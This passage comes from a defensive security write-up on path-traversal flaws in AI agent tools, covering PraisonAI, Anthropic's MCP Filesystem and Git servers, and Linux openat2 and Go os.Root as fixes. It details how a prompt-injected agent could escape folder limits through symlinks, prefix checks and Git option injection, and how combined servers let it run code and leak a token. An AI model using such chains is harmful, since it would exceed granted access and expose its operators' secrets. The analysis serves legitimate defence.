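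### Repairs that covered one tool at a time

PraisonAI's developers fixed the agent ID flaw in April 2026, but other components still put agent IDs into paths. In July, OSV published an advisory on history and terminal logs, whose paths the code built from a run ID and an agent ID. This flaw affects `praisonai` versions from 3.8.1 to 4.6.58, so it already existed at the time of the April fix. The code added `.jsonl` or `.log` to each path, which limited an attacker to files with those endings. That would have protected `/work/keys/token`, but not a terminal log into which someone had printed the token.

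In the published code, the functions that built these paths created any missing folders before returning the path. A check on the returned path would therefore have come too late to stop them from creating a folder outside the base folder, even when the agent had only requested a read.

Some later flaws were in arguments or tools that earlier repairs had not covered. The tool that lists files takes a folder and a search pattern. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31791* (2026), PraisonAI checked the folder with `_validate_path` but did not check the pattern, which can also contain `..`. This exposed the names, sizes and dates of files outside the workspace, but not their contents. The flaw has a severity of 5.3, and version 1.5.128 of `praisonaiagents` fixes it.

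The `multiedit` tool, which makes several changes to one file, had no path check. Averlon rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 and demonstrates the tool changing a file outside the workspace. Its demonstration of reading a file is weaker, because the tool reported an error and revealed none of the contents. According to the entry, the contents appear only when the requested edit matches text in the file.

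Averlon suggests copying the path checks from neighbouring tools, but some of those checks were also flawed. They relied on `is_path_within_directory()`, which made paths absolute without resolving symbolic links, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55540* (2026). A link inside the workspace could therefore point outside it and still pass. The record lists a severity of 7.1 and gives both 4.6.51 and 4.6.58 as the fixed version of `praisonai`, so the later one is the safer choice.

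The same tools checked paths against the workspace only if the developer had set one. Corgea's *PraisonAI Code agent tools fail open without a workspace boundary* describes an earlier repair that made the writing tool use the current folder by default. The reading and editing tools still accepted any absolute path when no workspace was set. The check worked in PraisonAI's official examples, which set a workspace. But a developer who forgot to set one got no protection and no error, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

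Plain absolute paths also caused problems in two other features. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61432* describes a search feature that added the workspace folder to relative paths but accepted absolute paths unchanged. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3527* (2026) concerns file mentions, which read a file when its path appears after `@file:` in a prompt. If the file wasn't in the workspace, PraisonAI treated the path as absolute and opened it without a check. This happened while the framework was preparing the prompt, before the model could refuse. A developer who applied this feature to text from another agent would let that agent choose which files PraisonAI read, without calling a tool.

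INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47394* (2026) calls a repair to PraisonAI's MCP server incomplete. The server offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. An earlier advisory had named four vulnerable functions in one file. The developers repaired three and missed the fourth, along with two similar functions the advisory had not mentioned. An outsider could read any file that the server's account could read, using a single call and no login. The severity is 8.7, and version 4.6.40 contains an updated fix.

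The earlier advisory had also identified a cause shared by the four functions. The code that received calls did not check arguments against each tool's declared format, and the developers left that code unchanged. Enforcing the format would have blocked unexpected arguments, but a harmful path is still valid text, so each function would also have needed a path check.

Most of these later reports concern neighbouring tools and arguments rather than the lines the developers had already corrected. The reports document faults but are not evidence of attacks. HOL's record, for example, does not mark the memory flaw as known to be exploited. The number of reports may partly reflect how closely researchers examined PraisonAI.

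Still, the developers had to add a path check to each tool separately, so they could forget it whenever they wrote a new one. They could instead make every tool open files through one shared function that requires a workspace. A tool could still call Python's ordinary `open` function, but an automated test could search the code for such calls before each release.

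## The MCP Filesystem server: checking that a path stays inside a folder

Anthropic's MCP Filesystem server has tools that read, write, edit, move, list and search files. It also has the single path check that PraisonAI lacked. According to a copy of its code on Glama, every tool that takes a path first passes it to one function, `validatePath`. Developers can easily find and repair a shared check, but a fault in it affects every tool that relies on it, and in 2025 a researcher found two faults in `validatePath`.

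Suppose the company connects its Publisher to this server and limits the server to one folder, `/work/report`. The Publisher's model requests a file by its path, and the server opens it. If the server runs under the Publisher's account, the operating system also lets it read `/work/keys/token`. Only `validatePath` then prevents the server from opening the token when the model requests a path copied from a supplier's PDF. Developers often call this kind of limit a sandbox, but the server enforces it in its own code, so a mistake there can remove it entirely.

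### Where the list of allowed folders comes from

The server's README, *Filesystem MCP Server*, describes two ways to set the allowed folders. A developer can list them on the command line that starts the server, usually through a configuration file. The client, which is the application that runs the model and calls the server's tools, can also send a list of "roots" when it connects. According to the README, the server reports an error instead of running if neither provides a folder. PraisonAI's tools, by contrast, accepted any absolute path when nobody had set a workspace.

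Roots from the client replace every folder on the command line, so the command line does not limit which folders the client can allow. If the company started the server with `/work/report` but the Publisher's client sent `/work` as a root, the server would accept `/work/keys/token`. The README still recommends roots, because a client can change them without restarting the server.

The Filesystem server's developers chose to treat roots as limits, which the protocol does not require. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and states that the protocol does not keep servers inside them. Clients must validate the roots they send, but the page only recommends that servers respect those boundaries and check paths against them.

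The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 also deprecates roots, so they still work, but new software should not adopt them. They stay in the specification for at least twelve months after that revision. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed the change because few clients and servers used roots and servers did not have to respect them. He adds that roots give a server information about the layout of the client's disk, which could help a malicious server look for files outside the intended folders.

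The new revision also changes how a server gets the list of roots. The server has to answer a tool call with a request for the roots, and the client then repeats the call with the list attached. The copy of the Filesystem server's code on Glama instead requests the roots as soon as a client connects. That part of the server would need rewriting because, according to the MCP Python SDK's documentation, servers can't initiate requests in sessions under the new revision.

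The specification suggests tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration as replacements. If the permitted folder were a tool parameter, the model would fill it in, and a misled Publisher could set it to `/work/keys`. The company should put the folder in the server's configuration, where no text from a PDF can change it.

### A neighbouring folder with the same beginning

CVE-2025-53110 was a flaw in how the server compared a path with an allowed folder. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's account of both flaws for the security company Cymulate, shows that `validatePath` treated the two as plain text and checked whether the path started with the folder's name. If the allowed folder is `/work/report`, then `/work/report/summary.md` passes, as it should. But `/work/report-private/pay.md` also passes because it starts with the same text, even though it is in a separate folder next to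 the allowed one.

The flaw exposed only paths that began with the same characters as the allowed folder's path, so the server would still have refused `/work/keys/token`. But names such as `report-old` and `report-backup` are common, and people often use such folders for files they have deliberately removed from the shared folder. An attacker who can create folders next to the allowed one can also choose a name that passes the check. The fix that OSV's advisory suggested for PraisonAI's agent IDs has the same weakness.

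GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rates the severity at 9.6 under version 3.1 of the scoring system, while OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) gives 7.3 under version 4.0.

### A refusal that the code mistook for a missing file

CVE-2025-53109 was a flaw in how the server handled symbolic links. The server's code recognised a link that led outside the allowed folder but approved the request anyway.

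The cause was the way the code handled errors. In many programming languages, a function that cannot continue "throws" an error, and a block of code called a handler can catch it and try something else. Reduced to its outline, the second half of `validatePath` worked like this:

```
try:
    real = resolve(path)              # follow every link
    if real is outside the allowed folders:
        throw "access denied"
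    return real
if anything above throws an error:    # meant for files that do not exist yet
    if the folder containing path is inside the allowed folders:
        return path
```

The handler was meant to let agents create files. The server cannot resolve the path of a file that doesn't exist yet, so the attempt throws an error, and the handler checks the folder that will contain the file instead.

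But the refusal was also an error, thrown inside the block that the handler covered. For example, `latest.md` is a link in `/work/report` that points to the token. Its path begins with `/work/report`, so it passes the text comparison. The code then resolves the link to `/work/keys/token`, finds that this is outside the folder and throws "access denied". The handler catches that error without checking what kind of error it is. It then checks the folder that contains the link, `/work/report`, finds that it is allowed and returns the original path. The tool opens `/work/report/latest.md`, and the operating system follows the link to the token.

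Unlike the prefix flaw, this one exposed any file that the server's account could open, provided that a suitable link existed. The server has no tool for creating links, so the link had to come from elsewhere. In Beber's demonstration, a user with few rights on the same computer created it, and Claude then followed it on behalf of a user with more rights. He also showed that writing a file outside the folder can lead to running code, since an operating system runs some files automatically when a user logs in. His warning about a complete takeover applies when the server or the application runs with administrator rights; with an ordinary account, the damage is limited to what that account can change.

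Beber noticed that after Claude opened a folder outside its limits, it compared the folder with the server's list of allowed folders and flagged a possible security vulnerability. The warning was correct, but the server had already opened the folder.

### Disclosure and patch

Beber found and reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July, 93 days after the report. The GitHub advisories for both appeared the same day.

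The records differ on which older versions are affected. GitLab lists versions up to 0.6.2 and those from 2025.1.14 until the patch as affected, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 as a fixed version. All of them treat 2025.7.1 as fixed, so that is the version to require.

Since the patch in version 2025.7.1, the server no longer accepts a folder just because its name begins like an allowed one, and a link inside an allowed folder no longer gives access to a file outside it. GitLab lists a separate code change for each fix. The later code on Glama also resolves links in the allowed folders' own paths when the server starts, so that `validatePath` compares real locations on both sides. This code calls `validatePath` before creating a folder, and again for each subfolder when it lists a whole tree. PraisonAI had faults in both folder creation and tree listing.

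### A check that handles all four cases

A correct check has to know where a path really leads, compare that place with the permitted folder, and treat every failure as a refusal. In outline:

```
ROOT = resolve("/work/report")      # once, when the program starts

function check(name):
    if name is empty, is absolute or contains a null byte: refuse
    path = ROOT + "/" + name

    if an entry exists at path:     # a link counts as an entry
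        real = resolve(path)        # follow every link
    else:
        real = resolve(parent of path) + "/" + last part of path

    if real does not begin with all the parts of ROOT: refuse
    return real                     # the tool opens this path

if any step fails: refuse
```

The table compares it with the old `validatePath` for four names that the Writer might propose. The old server resolved relative paths from its current folder, assumed here to be `/work/report`.

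| Proposed name | Where it leads | Old server | This check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `summary.md`, an existing file | `/work/report/summary.md` | allows | allows |
| `../report-private/pay.md`, in a sibling folder | `/work/report-private/pay.md` | allows | refuses |
| `latest.md`, a link to the token | `/work/keys/token` | allows | refuses |
| `october.md`, a new file | `/work/report/october.md` | allows | allows |

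For the file in the sibling folder, the check splits the root and the file's path at the slashes. The root has the parts `work` and `report`, and the file's path has `work`, `report-private` and `pay.md`. The check rejects the path because the second parts differ, even though `report-private` starts with `report`.

An entry exists for `latest.md`, so the check follows the link and gets `/work/keys/token`. The second part of that path is `keys`, so the check refuses it. No handler can reverse the refusal, because the only line that approves anything comes after the comparison.

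Nothing exists yet at `october.md`, so the check resolves the parent folder and adds the new name to the result. It does this only when the operating system reports no entry with that name. If the system reports a different error, such as a lack of permission, the check rejects the path.

A link can also point to a file that does not exist. The old server could not resolve such a link, so its handler, which was meant for missing files, would have checked the folder containing the link and approved the path. A write could then have created a file outside the allowed folder. The new check treats the link itself as an entry, so it tries to resolve the link, fails, and refuses the path.

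Refusing on every error blocks some harmless requests. If the Writer proposes `2026/october.md` and there is no folder called `2026`, the check cannot resolve the parent and the request is refused. The company's script would first have to check the folder's name in the same way and then create the folder. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, such refusals are acceptable.

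The check must resolve the root as well as the target. If `/work` were a link to `/srv/company`, every file under `/work/report` would resolve to a path beginning with `/srv/company/report`, and the server would refuse them all if it compared those paths with the unresolved `/work/report`. The outline resolves the root only once, at the start. If it did so for each request, anyone able to replace `/work/report` with a link could move the boundary.

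The order of the steps also matters. Tenable's *CVE-2025-67366* describes an unrelated MCP file server that checked the path before resolving links. The function that read the file then followed the link to a location the server had not checked. OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026) describes a third server whose check did not resolve links to their real locations.

Programmers who write servers in Python don't have to build the check themselves. The official Model Context Protocol toolkit for Python includes a function called `safe_join`, in the `path_security` module, that rejects absolute paths and null bytes, resolves the root and the target, and compares whole path components. Unlike the outline, it resolves the root on every call.

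The module also contains a simpler function that checks only the text of a path, counting how far each `..` climbs. It improves on PraisonAI's search for two dots because it accepts a name like `notes..final.md`. But it also accepts `archive/../summary.md`, which can lead outside the folder when `archive` is a link. The toolkit's documentation recommends `safe_join` whenever the program has the root folder's path, which a file tool always should.

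### What the check leaves open

Even a correct check leaves a race between checking the path and using it. The outline returns the resolved path, so the tool does not follow the original link again, but someone could still replace a folder along the resolved path with a link before the tool uses it. Preventing this requires help from the operating system.

Hard links also pass the check. If `/work/report/notes.md` is a hard link to the token file, its canonical path is inside the folder because there is no symbolic link to resolve.

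The check doesn't limit what an agent does inside the folder. The Filesystem server's `write_file` tool replaces an existing file without warning, so a misled Publisher could overwrite last month's report and still pass the check. The server labels this tool as destructive, and a client can use the label to ask a person for approval. But the label is only a hint, and the server carries out the call whether or not anyone approved it.

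The server's list of folders also does not distinguish reading from writing. The Publisher needs to read finished drafts and write reports, but if the company allows both folders, the Publisher can also change the drafts. To prevent this, the company can run the server in a Docker container, as the README describes, and connect the drafts folder as read-only. The container holds only the folders the company connects to it, so if the company leaves out `/work/keys`, a link to the token won't work inside the container, even if `validatePath` wrongly accepts it.

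Finally, the check applies only to tools that call it. If the Publisher also had a tool for running commands under the same account, it could read the token without going through the Filesystem server.

### How common path faults are in MCP servers

Plate and Compagna (2025), in *State of Dependency Management 2025* from the security company Endor Labs, report that 82% of MCP servers "use sensitive APIs that require careful security controls to avoid vulnerabilities". An API here is a function that a program can call, such as one that opens a file. Articles about MCP security often overstate this finding, saying that 82% of MCP servers are vulnerable to path traversal.

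Kennedy (2026), in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, restates the result for the same company. Among 2,614 implementations, 82% (about 2,140) used file operations prone to path traversal. This figure does not measure how many of them checked the path properly first. The Filesystem server has to open files to do its job, so it would presumably count towards the 82% both before and after its patch.

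Estimates of exploitable faults are much lower. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 600 to 1,650 of more than 19,000 repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, have an exploitable vulnerability. This includes every kind of vulnerability, so the share with an exploitable path fault should be smaller. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI system flagged turned out to be exploitable, which is a good reason to distrust counts of flagged vulnerabilities that haven't been checked for exploitability.

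Securin, another security company, reports path traversal vulnerabilities in 1,219 servers, nearly half of those it scanned. Differences between samples are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two companies were probably counting different things. Trend Micro's range is the better guide to the risk that a given server has an exploitable flaw, because it separates suspected flaws from confirmed ones. The 82% is closer to an estimate of how many servers need a folder check.

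## The MCP Git and Filesystem servers together: permissions that combine

A developer can connect several MCP servers to one agent, and each server checks only its own calls. In 2025 the security company Cyata found three vulnerabilities in Anthropic's official Git server. Cyata also showed that an attacker could make an agent connected to both the Git and Filesystem servers run programs the attacker chose, although neither server has a tool for running programs.

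Git records successive versions of a set of files. The files and their history form a repository, and Git keeps the history and settings in `.git`, a hidden folder inside the repository. The Git server gives a model tools for working with repositories, such as comparing two versions or recording a new one. Suppose the company keeps its reports in a Git repository at `/work/report` and connects the Publisher to both the Git and Filesystem servers.

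### Three faults in the Git server

A developer can name one repository when starting the Git server, to restrict the server to it. But the model also supplies a repository path with each call. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the server used the model's path without comparing it with the configured one. The Publisher could therefore work in any repository that the server's account could open. PraisonAI's faulty check, by contrast, had no configured folder to compare a path with.

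Most of the server's tools needed an existing repository, which would have kept the Publisher out of `/work/keys`, but the tool for creating repositories accepted any folder. As GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains, this meant the other tools could be used on any folder the server could access. Once `/work/keys` was a repository, those tools could show the token to the model.

The third fault was in the server's tools for comparing versions and switching between them, which passed the model's text straight to Git. The model was supposed to supply the name of a version, but Git reads an argument that starts with a dash as an option that changes how the command behaves. One such option writes the result of a comparison to a file of the caller's choice. Cyata calls this file deletion, because the result is usually empty and replaces whatever the file contained. Checking the repository's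 path would not have helped, because the harmful path arrived in an argument meant for a version name.

Many programs accept a double dash to mark the end of options. But in several Git commands, the double dash already separates versions from file names, so the version has to come before it, where Git can still read it as an option. King (2019), in *[PATCH 0/3] --end-of-options marker*, wrote that this made it hard to protect scripts, and proposed a separate marker. Git's manual now describes that marker, but *end of options* (2026) reports that programmers still confuse it with the double dash.

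The Git server's developers fixed the fault differently. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now rejects any value that starts with a dash, then uses Git to check that the value refers to an existing version. The second check is stronger because it accepts only names that Git can already resolve.

| CVE number | Fault | Repair | Fixed in | Severity (3.1 / 4.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
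| CVE-2025-68145 | Server ignored the configured repository | Resolves both paths, including links, and compares them | 2025.12.18 | 8.1 / 6.4 |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Tool created a repository in any folder | Developers removed the tool | 2025.9.25 | 8.8 / 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Git read the model's text as an option | Refuses a leading dash and checks that the version exists | 2025.12.18 | 7.1 / 6.3 |

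GitLab's records, including *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), give the higher scores and use version 3.1 of the scoring system. The lower scores, in NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026), use version 4.0. Version 4.0 separates harm to the faulty program from harm to other systems, and these records list only harm to other systems. The Hacker News appears to have swapped the scores of CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145. None of GitLab's three descriptions mentions that an attacker could run programs, which is the worst outcome for a company that has installed both servers.

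### How permission to write became permission to run

Git reads a repository's settings when it runs there, and some settings name a program for Git to start. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) states that such settings can make Git execute arbitrary commands. Anyone who can write the settings and get Git to run in that repository can therefore run a program. The Filesystem server gave permission to write the settings, and the Git server gave permission to run Git.

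According to Git's docs, it is generally safe to use Git to copy a repository from another computer, because Git doesn't copy the repository's settings or its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments. So an outsider can send the company a repository full of hostile files without gaining control of Git's settings. But it is not safe to run Git on a `.git` folder that came from an untrusted source.

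Letting an agent write files removes this protection. The settings are in an ordinary text file, and a misled agent can write an outsider's text into it. The Filesystem server's path check would correctly approve the write because the file is inside the allowed folder. The attack did not rely on the Filesystem server's own flaws.

Cyata's researchers first considered Git hooks, but a hook needs permission to execute, which the file-writing tools did not grant. The missing permission blocked hooks only by luck, and the researchers then found another Git feature that starts programs without it. The attack did not require the Filesystem server, because the file-writing tools built into some code editors at the time would also have worked.

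The tool for creating repositories made it easy to combine the two servers' permissions, since the model could create a repository wherever it could write. Removing the tool and enforcing the configured repository prevent that. But the agent can still combine the permissions if the configured repository is in a folder it can write to, as `/work/report` is. The published descriptions of the fixes cover only the Git server's own calls and include nothing that would keep another server's tools out of `.git`, so the company has to block that access itself.

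Git's one relevant defence is that, by default, it refuses to parse the settings of a repository that belongs to another user. But an MCP client usually starts local servers with its own privileges, so both of the Publisher's servers run under one account, and anything the Filesystem server writes belongs to the same user that runs Git.

If the company gives each server its own account, Git will refuse a repository that the Filesystem server's account created. The company must also deny that account write access to the existing repository's settings, because Git's ownership check does not test whether other accounts can edit them. Git's developers discussed the same problem among human users in 2017. *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks* describes a repository on a shared disk, where the least privileged person able to write the settings might run commands with the privileges of the most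 privileged person working there. The message proposes that Git use only the settings on a safe list. King wondered whether it would be simpler to take authority from outside the repository than to vet values inside it. King's approach is better for an agent, because a list of safe settings has to stay correct each time Git gains a feature.

### Reviewing the tools as a set

An attacker who redirects several agents can reach all the files those agents can access. With the Git and Filesystem servers, the attacker can do more than the servers' combined permissions suggest, because Git can start programs even though neither server lists a tool for running them. Such a program can also read `/work/keys/token`, since neither server's path check applies to it.

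A reviewer who checked the servers one at a time would find a file tool restricted to one folder and a Git tool restricted to one repository, and could reasonably approve both. The fault appears only when the two are considered together, so SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) recommends judging an agent's permissions as a whole.

| First permission | Second permission | Together | Separation that breaks the pair |
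| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a program's configuration | Run the program that reads it | Run code of the writer's choice | The writing tool has its own account, which cannot change the configuration |
| Read secrets | Send messages | Send the secrets to an outsider | No agent that reads the secrets can send messages or hand text to one that can |

Cyata's findings cover the reading half of the second pair. The Git server could put a file's contents into the model's context, the text the model works from, but did not send them anywhere. A later fault in the same server came closer to providing a way to send them out. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), the tool that selects files for the next recorded version accepted paths containing `..` that led outside the repository. An outside file could then become part of the repository's history and leave the computer when someone,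 or another tool, uploaded that history. The December repair checked the repository the model named, but not the file names in the same call. Version 2026.1.14 fixes this by leaving the selection to Git itself, which rejects such paths.

An agent can still combine the second pair, the reading tool and the sending tool, when they are in different servers. *Why MCP security is different* points out that all of an agent's servers share the model's context, so the model can copy text from one server's answer into a call to another. Two agents with one tool each can also combine them if one agent passes text to the other, as the theft from the staff database showed. Replacing the Publisher's model with an ordinary program prevents this for the token, because no model then reads the token.

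Developers can assemble such pairs without noticing. The README for the Model Context Protocol reference servers includes a sample configuration that lists the Filesystem server, the Git server, a GitHub server and a database server. The first two form the configuration pair, and the database and GitHub servers could form the other if the database held anything confidential. People copy samples like this one, even though it is only there to show the file's format.

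Those four servers make six pairs, and the seven reference servers that the README lists as current make 21. Checking pairs is still not enough, because a new permission can combine with an old one. A more thorough reviewer lists what each tool can read, write, run and send, adds whatever those permissions allow in combination, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The Publisher can write to `/work/report` and start Git there, which together let it run programs. Running programs lets it read the token, and because it can also post to the website, it can publish the token. A reviewer who stopped after the first round would miss the token's publication, the harm the company cares about most.

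The method depends on the reviewer's knowledge. A reviewer can't tell from a commit tool's name or description that Git's settings can start a program, so they have to know Git well enough to add that to the list.

### From "informative" to a release

Cyata sent Anthropic its first report, on the unchecked repository path and the reading of files through newly created repositories, on 24 June 2025. A day later, the report was marked "informative" rather than accepted as a vulnerability. Cyata's researchers kept looking for a more direct harm, and on 6 July they sent a second report covering the option fault and the running of programs. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The remaining fixes and the three CVE numbers followed on 17 December, 176 days after the first report, compared with 93 days for the Filesystem server's faults.

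The combination may have changed Anthropic's mind, but so may the option fault, which was also in the second report and needs no other server. Cyata's timeline gives no reasons for either decision.

SiliconANGLE dates the removal of the repository-creation tool to December as well. GitLab's record lists the fix in version 2025.9.25, whose number suggests a release in late September, and credits it to an outside contributor. That version still had the other two faults. The lowest version to accept is now 2026.1.14 because of the later fault in file selection. Cyata published its findings on 20 January 2026, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no known exploitation.

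### Who should own the combination

The Git server's developers are responsible for the three faults in the table, because they offered a setting that restricts the server to one repository and the server did not enforce it. It is harder to say who is responsible for the problem that remains after the repairs, which is that a file tool and a Git tool can together run a program even when both work as documented.

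In the README, the servers' maintainers disclaim part of the responsibility by describing the servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and asking developers to add safeguards suited to their own use. But Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, told SiliconANGLE that this is "the canonical Git MCP server, the one developers are expected to copy". Cyata sells software for controlling agents, and one faulty server is thin evidence for Tal's further claim that the whole MCP ecosystem needs deeper scrutiny. He is right on the narrower point, since a warning in a README does little for someone who installs the package from a sample configuration. The same project maintains both servers, so its developers were unusually well placed to notice how their permissions combine. The developer of an independent file server could not be expected to know every program that might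 read the files it writes.

The client is the only software with the full list of an agent's tools. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* recommends that clients with one-click installation start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let users grant more when needed. A client that followed this advice could give each server separate access to files without any Git-specific logic. But the advice is optional, and a user who grants both servers access to the same folder lets their permissions combine again.

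Responsibility for the combination then falls to the person who installs both servers. Cyata advises them to audit which servers run together, and Model Context Protocol's security policy makes whoever runs local servers with reduced privileges responsible for isolating them. Only the person who installed both knows that `/work/report` is both a repository and a folder the agent writes to, but many people who install these servers don't know that Git's settings can start a program.

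Mohiuddin's 2026 draft on MCP security describes a gap in responsibility. The application that runs the model relies on each server to limit its own effects, and the server relies on the application to send it vetted inputs. In practice, both assumptions often fail. A workable division would be for server authors to document which files their programs treat as instructions, and for client authors to isolate servers from one another by default. Whoever installs the servers would then have to approve a specific exception to let one tool write what another tool runs, which is much easier than identifying that combination unaided.

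## Letting the operating system confine a path: openat2, Landlock and Sandlock

Even after a correct folder check, another program can change a shared folder before the file opens. Linux can prevent this race between check and use by enforcing a limit while the kernel looks up the path.

### A correct check that goes out of date

Suppose the company gives both the Writer and the Publisher access to `/work/report`. The Writer can also run commands, so a misleading PDF could cause it to create a symbolic link. The Publisher has to repost `october.md`, and its file tool checks the path before opening the file.

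| Time | Publisher's tool | Writer | What `october.md` is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | Resolves the path, finds it inside `/work/report` and approves it | | An ordinary report |
| 1 ms | | Replaces the report with a link to `/work/keys/token` | A link to the token |
| 2 ms | Opens the approved path and reads the token | | A link to the token |

The check was correct at 0 ms, but the path it approved is only text. When the tool opens that path, the kernel looks up every part again and uses whatever it finds at that moment. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper about agents that use web browsers, traces the same fault to Unix programs that checked a file's permissions by name and then opened it by name.

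The times in the table are illustrative. In an ordinary program the gap is often well under a millisecond, so an attacker may need many attempts. In a pipeline the gap can be much longer. If the company's script checks the file at the hand-off and the Publisher's model spends 20 seconds on the draft before calling its tool, a process the Writer left running has 20 seconds to replace the file.

The race can happen only if someone can change the folder. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, writes that checking a path first can be enough when attackers have no access to the local file system. If the Writer could only send text, a check like the Filesystem server's would be enough. But Neil adds that an attacker can gain such access indirectly, for example when a program unpacks an archive that contains a symbolic link.

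Checking again just before opening shortens the gap without closing it. Telling the kernel to refuse a link in the last part of the path doesn't close it either, because the Writer can replace a folder earlier in the path.

Neil also describes a race within a single lookup. Suppose the Publisher receives the name `2026/october/../../keys/token`. Starting in `/work/report`, the kernel enters `2026` and then `october`, and the two `..` parts should bring it back to `/work/report`, which has no `keys` folder. If the Writer moves `october` up into `/work/report` while the kernel is inside it, the first `..` leads to `/work/report` and the second to `/work`, and the kernel continues to `/work/keys/token`. A check that counts how far each `..` climbs would accept this name, because the path as written never rises above its starting point.

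### Making the check part of the opening

A program can avoid the gap by applying the limit and opening the file in one operation. Linux's long-standing `openat` call does part of this by starting the lookup from a file handle on a folder. According to the Linux man page *openat(2)*, this prevents races in which someone changes a folder in the first part of a path during the call. If the Publisher opens `/work/report` once at startup, nobody can redirect it later by replacing `/work` or `/work/report` with a link, because the handle still refers to the original folder.

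However, `openat` still accepts absolute paths, relative paths that lead out of the folder, and links that lead elsewhere by default, according to a proposal for the Go programming language.

The newer call `openat2`, available since Linux 5.6, lets a program restrict the whole lookup. In outline, the Publisher's tool would work like this:

```
FOLDER = open("/work/report")        # once, when the program starts

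function open_report(name):
    file = openat2(FOLDER, name, RESOLVE_BENEATH + RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
    if the call fails: refuse
    return file                      # an open file, not a path
```

The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* describes several restrictions on how a path is resolved. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any step of the lookup leaves the starting folder. It also rejects every absolute path and every symbolic link to one. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the starting folder as the root of the file system, so a path that would otherwise lead outside the folder resolves to a location inside it. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` rejects any path that contains a symbolic link, but does not restrict `..`.

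The table shows each restriction used alone, with a handle on `/work/report`. Here `current.md` is a link to `summary.md` in the same folder.

| Name | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `summary.md` | opens | opens | opens |
| `../keys/token` | refuses | looks for `/work/report/keys/token` | opens the token |
| `/work/keys/token` | refuses | looks for `/work/report/work/keys/token` | opens the token |
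| `latest.md`, a link to `/work/keys/token` | refuses | looks for `/work/report/work/keys/token` | refuses |
| `current.md` | opens | opens | refuses |

`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits a folder that holds a complete system, such as an unpacked container image, whose absolute links should stay within the image. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is better for the Publisher because the call fails on a bad name, so the company can see that something has gone wrong. With `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, the Publisher could create or open a different file from the one requested without getting an error.

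With the new tool, the swap in the timeline no longer exposes the token. If the Writer replaces the report with a link before the call, the kernel refuses to open it. If the Writer does so afterwards, the tool already has the original report open, so the link has no effect. The Writer can still edit that file, though, so a program that inspects a draft's contents should first make its own copy, then inspect and publish that copy.

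When someone moves a folder during the lookup, as in the `october` example, the kernel may not be able to confirm that a `..` stayed inside. The call then fails with an error that allows the program to retry. The Publisher should limit its retries, because otherwise a Writer that kept moving folders could keep it retrying indefinitely.

The second restriction in the outline blocks "magic links", which are entries found mostly in Linux's `/proc` folder. They behave like symbolic links but can lead directly to an object outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but this may change, so the manual recommends requesting both restrictions.

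### A library version in Go

The standard C library on most Linux systems has no wrapper for `openat2`, so programmers have to call it through the generic `syscall` function. Go's `os.Root`, introduced in version 1.24 in 2025, provides much the same protection. A program opens a folder as a root and then opens, creates or removes files through it. Neil suggests using it wherever code joins a fixed folder to a name supplied from outside. PraisonAI's Action Orchestrator joined paths this way in Python.

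On Unix systems, the first version of `os.Root` used the older `openat` family of calls and checked paths itself. This made paths with many directories slower to open, and Neil suggested that `openat2` could speed it up. That version also had no functions for renaming files or creating links. `os.Root` follows symbolic links that stay inside the root but, according to Go's documentation, refuses absolute ones.

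The protection `os.Root` provides varies by platform. On Windows, it keeps the folder open so that nobody can rename or delete it, and blocks reserved device names. In Go compiled to JavaScript, the underlying file functions have no equivalent of `openat`, so the race remains. On WASI, an interface for running WebAssembly programs, the protection depends on the implementation. A file tool tested on Linux can therefore have different security on these platforms, even with the same source code.

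`openat2` is specific to Linux. FreeBSD's first equivalent, `O_BENEATH`, had a bug that made it insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with a version modelled on Linux's.

### Hard links, mounts and harmless links

None of these restrictions stops a hard link to the token, for the same reason that the Filesystem server's check doesn't.

Mounted folders cause a similar problem. An administrator can use a bind mount to make `/work/keys` also appear at `/work/report/keys`, and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would then allow `keys/token`. Adding `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` blocks any path that crosses a mount point. `os.Root` doesn't block bind mounts because, Neil explains, creating one requires administrator rights, while any ordinary user can create a symbolic link. That makes sense for an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, but it doesn't help when the administrator mounts the wrong folder by mistake.

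The stricter settings can also block useful files. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects an absolute link to `/work/report/summary.md` even though the target is inside the folder. The company can fix this by making the link relative. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` is harder to use reliably. The Linux manual pages warn that a program can suddenly fail after a system update turns part of a familiar path into a link, and that `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` can cause the same problem with bind mounts.

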